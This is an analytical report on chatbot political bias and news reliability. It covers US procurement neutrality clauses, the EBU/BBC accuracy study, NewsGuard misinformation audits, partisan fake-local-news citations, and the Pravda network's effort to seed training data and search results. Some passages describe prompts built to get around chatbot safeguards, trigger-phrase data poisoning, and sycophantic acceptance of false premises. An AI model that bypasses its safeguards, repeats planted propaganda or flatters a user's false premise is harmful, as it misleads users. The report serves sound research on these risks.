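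The clause now addresses neutrality mostly through the government's powers rather than the contractor's duties. The government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, they must also hand over documents and test methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is limited to 25% of the order.

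The clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued the clause as a departure from its normal regulations, so formal rulemaking still has to follow.

The Pentagon took a different approach. Its guidance of 20 October, one day after GSA's clause took effect, keeps the language of unbiased AI principles and makes compliance mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). It provides templates for choosing which documents to request, instructing bidders and writing the contract, and each part of the department can adapt them to the risk involved. A company that sells the same model to a civilian agency and to the army may therefore face different wording on neutrality.

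### Objections from industry and free-speech groups

Companies objected mainly that they could not promise what the June draft demanded. Many contractors build products on models someone else trained. Their trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, told GSA that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (CGP, 2026). Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of another company's model and urged GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

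Testing was another complaint. The June draft allowed unannounced government tests. The law firm Jenner & Block notes that the government would have had to reveal its benchmarks only when it used a finding of bias against a contractor. The software industry group BSA asked for widely available test methods instead, and for a duty limited to "commercially reasonable efforts". The final clause comes close to granting the limited duty. Widely available test methods matter at least as much, because scores depend heavily on the test, as the conflicting results for Gemini models show.

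Free-speech groups worry about who will decide what counts as ideological. In April 2026, the civil-society groups CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy and EPIC (2026) commented on an earlier draft that named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma. They argued that ideological neutrality can't be defined or measured technically, and that a contract can't demand unbiased models while listing disfavoured views. They saw the draft as part of an effort to use federal spending to put political pressure on AI companies.

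Paired prompts and readers' ratings can detect some kinds of bias, so the claim about measurement goes too far if it means that nothing useful can be measured. But the groups are right that no test produces a single number for neutrality, so an official who wants to punish a company can choose a test that it fails. Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, raised this concern again about the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" in the final clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also saw some room for an official to pressure a vendor, but considered the final clause much less open to political abuse than the earlier draft.

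The constitutional question is less clear. The First Amendment protects companies as well as individuals, and Fisher and colleagues cite Supreme Court rulings that treat content moderation as protected speech. The government can respond that it is choosing what to buy and not restricting private sales. That response is stronger if a company can meet the terms with a separate system prompt for government users than if it has to retrain a model it sells to everyone, because retraining would also change what private users read.

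### China's legal requirements

China regulates the politics of model answers directly. Its 2023 rules on "core socialist values" apply to generative AI services offered to the public, and also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The US rules bind only companies that want federal business, and those companies can still sell partisan chatbots to other customers.

Under the Chinese rules, providers are supposed to improve the accuracy of generated content, but a true statement about the 1989 killings in Beijing can still be forbidden because of its political effect. The US order formally gives priority to truth and has no comparable list of forbidden facts. Its opposition to DEI could still make a supplier cautious about well-supported findings on racial discrimination, since the order includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it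 criticizes.

Foreign rules can also matter to American buyers, because Chinese models often refuse questions about Chinese politics. Under OMB's memorandum, an agency can ask a vendor what changes it made to a model to comply with another government's regulations. BSA wanted GSA to drop a similar disclosure requirement from its clause, or to limit it to models that a company had specially altered at a foreign government's request.

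## How accurately chatbots report the news and whom they cite

Chatbots often make mistakes about the news, but researchers haven't shown that most of these mistakes favour a political side. Bias can also come from the web pages a chatbot finds and cites, even if the model behind it has no political bias. In tests before the 2026 US midterm elections, chatbots frequently cited partisan websites made to look like local newspapers and almost never told users that the sites were partisan.

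### Who gets news from chatbots

In 2025, 7% of online news users got news from a chatbot each week, as did 15% of those under 25. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use a year later at 10% overall and 17% in the youngest age group. It is a chapter in the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute *Digital News Report* (2026), which draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. In the United States, 13% of adults told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that they used chatbots to get news, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

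People who are very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%) are more likely than average to use chatbots for news, probably because they are more interested in news. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions about a story, which is the most common use. About a third ask for the latest news, and a third ask how reliable a news source is.

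Few people click through from a chatbot's answer to the original report. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often do so, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The gap exists largely because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. A little under half of those users said they always or often click through, though people may overstate how often they do.

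### The EBU and BBC study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* is the most detailed test of chatbots' news answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and published it in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, collected more than 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

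All the broadcasters asked the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The organisers based these on what audiences search for. Each question came with an instruction to use that broadcaster's own sources where possible. The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 of their journalists rated them without knowing which chatbot had written each one. On each criterion, the journalists rated an answer as having no problems, some problems or significant problems. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

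| Criterion | What the journalists checked | Answers with significant problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the cited pages support the claims | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether the facts and direct quotes are right | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough facts and viewpoints to understand the issue | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer separates the two and credits opinions to the right people | 6% |
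| Editorialising | Whether the answer adds a value judgement that readers could attribute to the broadcaster | 6% of the answers that used its content |

Of the 2,709 answers to the core questions, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some kind.

Many of the errors came from outdated information. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May three of the four chatbots still named him as the current pope in some answers. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Excluding sourcing problems, answers had significant problems most often when the question was whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war (48% of answers), followed by the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake (47%). Answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had them least often (9%).

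Not all of the 45% of answers with significant problems were false. The next table gives the share of answers with such problems for each chatbot, with some shares calculated from the study's counts.

| Chatbot | Any criterion | Sourcing | Facts | Quotes (of answers with quotes) | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
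| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall score but the fewest answers with significant factual errors, not counting errors in quotes. Its poor sourcing considerably raised the average share of answers with a significant problem, which would have been about 34% without Gemini.

An answer without a link to a specific page counted as a significant sourcing problem, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. More than half of its answers credited a broadcaster wrongly or in a way that nobody could check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited CBC News three times, but none of its five links led to CBC. Testers had told Gemini to use the broadcaster's sources, and the EBU suspects that it responded by naming the broadcaster without using its pages. Ordinary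 users rarely give this instruction, so they may see this fault less often.

The other chatbots had sourcing problems too. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT for a question about the "Gulf of America" but used only three. The other six included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. A long list of links can make an answer look better researched than it is. Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

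### Whether the answers are improving

The BBC had run a smaller version of the test with answers from December 2024. In that round, 51% of 362 answers had a significant problem, compared with 37% of 237 answers to the BBC's questions in the later round. The 95% confidence interval for this drop is about 6 to 22 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which is small enough to be chance. The share that failed to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%.

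Two changes in the method make the improvement hard to interpret. The organisers had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer of them covered fast-moving stories, which chatbots handle worst. That could have made the chatbots look better. But the second round also used free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity instead of the paid versions used in the first, which could have made them look worse.

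The EBU doesn't appear to have published a newer round, though it said when it released the study that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results. Those results describe GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models.

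In a more recent test, testers asked several chatbots 75 questions about the Scottish election of May 2026, and on average 44.4% of the answers were at least partly wrong, according to *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation*. The figure was 46.2% for ChatGPT and 9% for Grok. The comparable share in the EBU's data is about 48%, counting both minor and significant factual errors. These results suggest that factual errors were still common in 2026. They don't show that chatbots failed to improve, because questions about a regional election are probably harder than questions about world news.

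### What the study can't show

The journalists judged how chatbots had used work from their own outlets. They know this coverage and can spot an altered quote, but they also have a reason to be strict, since publishers fear losing readers to chatbots and the EBU wants regulators to hold AI companies to account. CBC/Radio-Canada was one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the chatbots' names prevented journalists from favouring one company over another, but they could still have been too hard on all four.

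The share of answers rated as having a significant problem also varied widely between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 core answers, so chance could move a result by about nine points either way, but the range is much wider than that. Some of the variation may reflect how well the chatbots handle each language, and some how strict the journalists were, but the study can't separate the two.

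The journalists did not apply the same criteria to answers written by other journalists or to ordinary news reports, so the study has no human baseline. A radio bulletin, for example, would always fail the sourcing criterion because it has no links. The study also did not compare chatbots with what people would find through a search engine. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that did include search engines, using false claims spread by foreign states. The next section covers that test.

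The chatbots may also have done better in the test than they do in ordinary use, because many of the broadcasters lifted the blocks that normally stop AI companies from reading their websites. With the blocks in place, a chatbot may base its answer on whatever other pages are available.

### Errors that happen to help one side

The EBU study measured the quality of the answers but did not record which political side each error helped. Many of its examples concern politics, and the errors in them do not all help the same side.

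Two chatbots made opposite mistakes when asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. For Radio France, Gemini treated a satirical radio segment as evidence that he had. For the Georgian broadcaster GPB, Perplexity found no coverage of the subject on GPB's site and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. Both mistakes came from careless use of sources, though Musk's supporters could complain about the first answer and his critics about the second.

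ChatGPT also made climate change look less important than its source did. It wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 "analyzed" extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 events in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. This factual error favours one side, but it is the only example of its kind, so it is weak evidence that ChatGPT systematically plays down climate change.

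To detect a systematic bias, researchers would have to code every error by the political side it helps, then check whether one side benefits more often than chance would predict. The EBU's questions are not ideal for this because many concern right-wing politicians, such as Trump, Orbán and Marine Le Pen, so a chatbot that made mistakes at random would make more of them about the right. A better test would pair each of these questions with a similar one about a left-wing politician.

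### Slant in summaries of the news

Editorialising is one of two EBU criteria that come closer to measuring slant. The journalists found it in 141 of the 2,221 answers that used their outlet's content, and Gemini had the highest rate, at 11%. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, ChatGPT replied that his methods were often "simplistic, even flawed" and cited RTBF, which had used neither word.

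The same question about tariffs also produced a slant in Trump's favour. In its answer to Radio-Canada, Copilot presented the White House's explanation of the calculation as fact, although several economists had disputed it. The journalists recorded this as a failure to separate opinion from fact. Averaging the two answers would roughly cancel out their slants, but each user would have read only one of them.

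Context, the other criterion, covers what an answer leaves out. In an answer about Chinese exports, Copilot drew on a Czech Radio debate between two opposing speakers and mentioned the views of only one. Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, about twice as often as the other chatbots. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot wrote the shortest answers. But unlike the Washington Post's 30-word test, the EBU study doesn't show that short answers leave out more of one side's arguments.

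Its measure of editorialising is also narrow, because it only counts judgements that readers might attribute to the broadcaster, and so would miss a slanted sentence based on another outlet's work. Researchers could test for slant directly by giving a model pairs of articles about the same event from left- and right-leaning outlets, and having readers from both sides compare each summary with its original. The model would be slanting the news if its summaries consistently left out more of one side's arguments, but only toning it down if they moved both sides' articles closer to the centre.

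### How web search can add bias

As the first section explained, the search terms, the ranking of the results and the pages themselves can all bias an answer, whatever the model's own political lean. The answer also depends on which pages the chatbot can read, since some site owners block it, and on which of those it uses and cites.

The sources a chatbot cites can depend heavily on which pages it can access. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were Wikipedia pages. The EBU suggests that the Canadian lawsuit against OpenAI may be the reason, though it doesn't know how the case affected ChatGPT's choice of sources. If reputable news organisations block chatbots while political groups allow them, the pages available to chatbots will become more partisan even if the model doesn't change.

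Sources can also slant an answer even when every statement in it is true. When RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland, and left out the two constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in power. Czech Radio found that ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a site that Czech military intelligence had linked to Russian disinformation. More recently, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported similar findings from Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group.

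Language and location also affect which sources chatbots use. GPB reported that most answers to its Georgian questions relied on English-language summaries, despite the instruction to use its own site. When Radio-Canada asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT's answer gave Canada and Mexico as the main targets. Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT gave the European Union. These were different chatbots, so the difference may not be due to location, but relying on local coverage would produce this kind of difference.

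### Partisan sites that pose as local news

Chatbot answers about local elections are especially vulnerable to one-sided sources because few outlets cover those elections. Researchers call a search topic with few reliable pages a data void. Anyone who publishes a handful of articles on such a topic has a good chance of becoming the source for a chatbot's answer.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited seven chatbots using election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that look like local news outlets but belong to political networks. Politico published the audit on 25 September 2026. In Alaska, for example, American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator, though neither site's name indicates this.

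Of the 168 answers, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site. The percentages that Novaknown gives for each chatbot correspond to these counts:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site (of 24) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 |
| Copilot | 13 |
| Perplexity | 13 |
| Claude | 12 |
| Gemini | 10 |
| Meta AI | 9 |
| Grok | 7 |

With only 24 answers each, most of the chatbots are too close to rank. The difference between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, since their 95% confidence intervals (51–85% and 15–49%) don't overlap.

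Only one of the 168 answers told the user that a cited site was partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. Partisan sites can publish accurate information, and the audit did not measure how many answers were false. But users can't allow for a source's political motives if they don't know about them.

The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This gap may not reflect political bias, because NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, and even a chatbot that picked articles at random would then cite the left more often. Comparing each site's citations with the number of articles it published would show whether the chatbots also preferred left-leaning sites. The imbalance matters to voters either way. But if publishing volume is the cause, the right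 could reverse it by publishing more, and retraining the model to be more even-handed might not help.

NewsGuard designed its prompts around partisan sites, so the 48.2% is not the share of all election answers in which chatbots cite them. NewsGuard also sells source ratings, including a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and an audit that finds missing warnings about sources helps advertise that product. This commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, but not to dismiss the result.

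The US public broadcaster NPR tested ChatGPT on competitive House races, and about half of the chatbot's answers (19) cited a network of fake local news sites, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Ten of the sites each promoted a single Democrat. NPR could not find out who ran them.

Such a site can affect a chatbot's answer. When NPR asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan". It cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann. A model with no preference between the parties could have given the same answer, because a candidate with more pages on the subject will seem to care about it more.

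Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting the sites in this network. That suggests better ranking or filtering can reduce the problem. But Google hasn't solved the problem, since Gemini cited partisan sites in 10 of its 24 answers in NewsGuard's audit a month earlier. NPR's test can't show whether ChatGPT favours Democratic sites over Republican ones, because the network it looked at mostly promotes Democrats. Neither test measured whether the answers changed anyone's vote, which a later section discusses.

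### Chatbots as judges of media bias

A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess sources they are unsure about. This is especially common in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and in countries where trust in news is low, such as Hungary and Romania.

Sakhawat and colleagues also tested how well the 26 models in their Political Compass audit judge political bias. The models read the headline and first paragraph of 1,063 English-language articles and rated each on a seven-point scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The researchers compared these ratings with labels from Ground News, which combines the ratings of several media-monitoring organisations.

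On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points too far to the left. A model would make about the same average error if it labelled one in four centrist articles "lean left" and the rest correctly. We would expect a model that judged the news from a left-wing position to make the opposite error and place centrist articles too far to the right.

The models also recognised far-left articles much more accurately than far-right ones. The general shift to the left could explain at least part of this. If a model rates everything slightly too far left, it will rate some far-right articles as "right", but it can't rate far-left articles any further left because the scale ends there. Users may therefore think a far-right site is more moderate than it is.

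A model's economic score on the Political Compass did not predict how badly it misjudged right-leaning outlets. The gap between far-right and far-left errors seemed smaller in more culturally progressive models, but this result was not statistically significant either (p = 0.066).

The labels are a weak standard because they describe outlets rather than individual articles. If a far-right site publishes a neutral report about a storm, the report is still labeled far right, and a model that correctly rates it neutral is scored as three points off. For this reason, *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* treats the labels as a benchmark and not as the truth.

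Real users would also usually name the outlet, which lets a model draw on what it has learned about the outlet's reputation. This should help with established newspapers but not with new sites. The Alaska Independent registered its web address on 30 May 2026, so a model trained before then would have no information about it. The chatbot would have to search for information about the owner, and a user who doesn't suspect the site has no reason to request that search.

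## When chatbots repeat false claims

How often chatbots repeat false claims depends on what testers ask and how they score the answers. In January 2026, NewsGuard found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of their answers, but it had written some of the prompts to elicit falsehoods. NPR left out such prompts in a July test with NewsGuard. The six chatbots it tested debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and left them completely unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

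### Four routes to a false answer

A model can learn a false claim in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained. When researchers gave it the first sentence of a false story about US-Ukrainian "biolabs" from the Russian state outlet RT, it completed the article almost word for word.

A chatbot can also repeat a false claim by accepting a false premise in a question. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. NPR and NewsGuard then asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. Listing possible military reasons would have repeated the claim, but all of the chatbots rejected the premise, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

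A chatbot that searches the web can repeat false claims from the pages it finds. When NewsGuard asked how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te, Copilot cited an article on AmigoNews.net that claimed 8 million. The site belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

Some users ask chatbots for false claims. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* mentions that OpenAI shut down a Russian campaign that had used ChatGPT to spread propaganda before Germany's federal election. In such cases, the chatbot misleads the people who later read the text, not the user who requested it.

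A company can block an unreliable site from its chatbot's search results, but this doesn't correct false claims the model has already learned. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, argues that only a full retraining can correct them. This is too strong, since Anthropic used a system prompt to correct Claude's error about who was president, although no system prompt could list every falsehood in the training data.

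### NewsGuard's recurring audits

NewsGuard has audited the leading chatbots since July 2024, at first monthly and now quarterly. Each audit uses 10 false claims that are spreading at the time. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes three prompts for each claim, or 30 per chatbot. The "innocent user" prompt asks neutrally whether the claim is true. The "leading prompt" treats the claim as true and asks for more details. The "malign actor" prompt tries to get the chatbot to write misinformation, and sometimes includes instructions for getting around its safeguards.

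Analysts then label each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim and adds only a warning to be cautious counts as misinformation.

The table shows the results of several audits. The first row uses counts from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and the third uses counts from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025). Some of the other percentages are calculated from the ones NewsGuard published.

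| Audit | False claim repeated | No response | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a false-claim rate of more than 28%, the newest rate on NewsGuard's public pages. The audit covered ChatGPT-5.2 and other chatbots as they were in January 2026.

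NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025, but comparing July 2024 with July 2025 would show a fall from 30% to 20%. The rate also jumped by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, which is probably too fast for changes in the models to be the main cause. A more likely cause is that NewsGuard picks new claims each time. Each audit uses only 10 claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats in response to all three prompts would add 10 points. The audits therefore don't provide good evidence that chatbots have become more or less likely to repeat falsehoods since 2024.

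In NewsGuard's tests, chatbots have almost stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard attributes this to web search, which lets them answer questions about events after their training. The share of responses that debunked the false claim rose from 51% in August 2024 to 65% in August 2025. A user in 2025 was more likely than a year earlier to get a correct answer, and in some months also more likely to get a false one.

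Chatbots differ widely in how often they repeat false claims. In August 2025, Claude repeated them in 10% of its answers and Gemini in about 17%, according to The Decoder. Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier, but in August 2025 it repeated almost half of them.

### How leading questions raise the rate

Most questions that begin with "why" are about things that happened, so a model trained on ordinary text tends to respond with an explanation. If the chatbot searches the web, it may take its search terms from the question, and the pages that best match a search such as "Ukraine bombed monastery" are likely to make that claim. Sycophancy can also make the model more likely to agree with the premise if it treats the premise as the user's opinion.

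NewsGuard's public summaries don't give separate rates for the three kinds of prompt. The best figures on how a prompt's wording affects the answer come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. For *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and counted how many answers cited sources linked to the Russian state.

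| Type of question | Example | Answers citing such sources (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What are the main obstacles to peace? | 11 |
| Biased | Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war? | 18 |
| Malicious | A "journalist" requests details of how Ukraine and NATO are dragging out the war for profit | 24 |

The difference between neutral and malicious questions is 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 23. The difference between neutral and biased questions is small enough that it could be due to chance. The effect of wording also varied by chatbot. ChatGPT provided almost three times as many Russian sources for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while Grok provided about the same number for each.

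These are citations, not false claims, and a chatbot can cite RT to contradict it. The three questions on each topic also differ in substance, because a request for evidence of a NATO plot concerns something that mostly pro-Russian outlets cover. NPR's pairs of questions ("did this happen?" and "why did this happen?") are a cleaner design, but NPR published only the combined results. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a June 2026 audit of six chatbots, also reports "acute fragility under imperfect prompts".

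NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts by arguing that many real users have agendas or false assumptions. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but a weaker one for averaging them with the innocent ones, because nobody has shown that real users divide equally into the three groups. Suppose chatbots repeated a claim for 10% of innocent prompts, 25% of leading ones and 70% of malign ones. The average would be 35%, more than three times the risk for someone who asked in good faith.

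### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Desmarais (2026) reports in *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* that the network consisted of 370 sites, 286 of them active in April 2026. NewsGuard says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, which spread 207 false claims.

Few people seem to read the network's sites. The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, concluded that the sites are meant for machines, and that the network floods the web so that its claims end up in training data and search results, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers.

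Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested this theory a month later in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They entered the same 13 prompts into four chatbots, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
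|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 15 false stories that the network had spread | 13 prompts: 5 from NewsGuard's report, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
| Wording | Included prompts designed to evade safeguards | Mostly plain questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" |
| Counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
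| Failure rate | 33% | 5% |

Nearly every difference in design would push NewsGuard's rate higher. NewsGuard used more provocative prompts, counted more answers as failures and included chatbots that may have been weaker. Timing probably matters too. NewsGuard says it tests claims while they are spreading, and that later replications get better answers because fact-checks have appeared by then. This fits an informal retest by a writer for the University of Technology Sydney, in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, November 2025). NewsGuard's report may have helped to debunk the claims that Alyukov and colleagues reused.

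Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids. All 34 citations came in response to prompts on obscure claims or to NewsGuard's prompts, which were also very specific. The three prompts on widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if flooding had worked, the citations should have appeared for every kind of prompt.

The data support this explanation better for the citations than for the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers cited a Pravda link as support. About 14 came from Gemini, while almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Most of the falsehoods must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as other web pages or the models' training.

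The two theories also overlap. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets data voids, because it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the same subject. But a network that republishes everything will fill data voids even without targeting them. Lawfare similarly argues that a claim repeated across enough fringe sites can fill a void and reach chatbots through search.

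Neither test provides much evidence about the network's effect through training data, which could take years to appear. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. The archive contained 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Chatbots tested in spring 2025 could hardly have learned much from 37 pages, although some companies also collect pages themselves.

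Even 40,000 pages are a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly 2 billion pages a month. DFRLab replies that small amounts can matter, and cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. That is much easier than changing what a model says about a war that millions of other documents describe.

Inclusion in Common Crawl's archive doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce a text either. Llama reproduced the RT article on biolabs, which had been archived at least 17 times, but nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab checked several archived pages from a group of pro-China sites and found no article text, because the articles load through JavaScript, which the archive's crawler doesn't run. The sites' press releases don't depend on JavaScript, however, and Llama reproduced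 one almost word for word.

The evidence so far suggests that the Pravda network seldom reaches people who ask chatbots ordinary questions. Maristany de las Casas found only two links to it in 300 answers. Better-known state outlets such as RT and Sputnik may be a bigger problem, since 18% of those answers cited a source linked to the Russian state.

### Newer models and smaller languages

In June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language published a government-sponsored test of 60 models. It asked them 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, in English, Estonian and Russian (Ars Technica, *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda*, 2026). The models had no web search, so the test measures what they had learned in training and how they handle loaded questions.

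Claude Fable 5 came first with a score of 95.2, while all four models from the French company Mistral scored below 40%. Claude Opus 4.5 did the grading and could have favoured other Claude models, though disinformation experts validated its grades. In a separate test in April 2026, NewsGuard found that Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about Russia, Iran and China 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French, Desmarais reports.

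How well chatbots handle false claims can depend heavily on the language of the question. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) audited ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor*. In Russian and Chinese, the chatbots made false claims or failed to respond more than half the time. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but all five languages have large news industries.

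There is less evidence on small languages. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) put four provocative questions to five chatbots in Latvian and Russian. It found that Grok used Kremlin propaganda sources the most and that Gemini was the most neutral, but four questions are too few to rank chatbots reliably.

Small languages could be at a disadvantage because they have fewer fact-checks. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those that none had addressed, according to Abu-Fadel. Fact-checkers may prefer claims that are easier to refute, so their articles may not explain the whole difference. However, chatbots can make corrections written in one language available in another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that a chatbot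 had found and summarised for him the only debunk of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

### Whether the errors favour one side

Like the EBU study, these audits don't record which party each false claim helps, so they can't show whether chatbots' errors favour the left or the right. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots contained a factual error, but that figure doesn't show which side the errors favour either.

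The tests of foreign propaganda have a similar limit. All the false claims in NPR's test came from Russia, China or Iran, so any that a chatbot repeated would help one of those governments. The result doesn't show whether chatbots are just as likely to repeat false claims that help Ukraine or Taiwan.

Chinese chatbots show the clearest sign of a political lean. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. Most of the gap came from refusals. A refusal doesn't spread the claim, but it leaves the user without a correction on subjects where the Chinese government would not want one.

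In American politics, chatbots could plausibly make errors that favor either side. Republicans' posts on X received more Community Notes than Democrats' posts, so a chatbot that repeated claims from social media at random might more often repeat false claims that help the right. But a left-leaning model might be slower to doubt a false claim about a conservative. A proper test would need equal numbers of false claims that favor each party, matched for how widely they had spread and how many fact-checks were available.

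### Compared with search engines and social media

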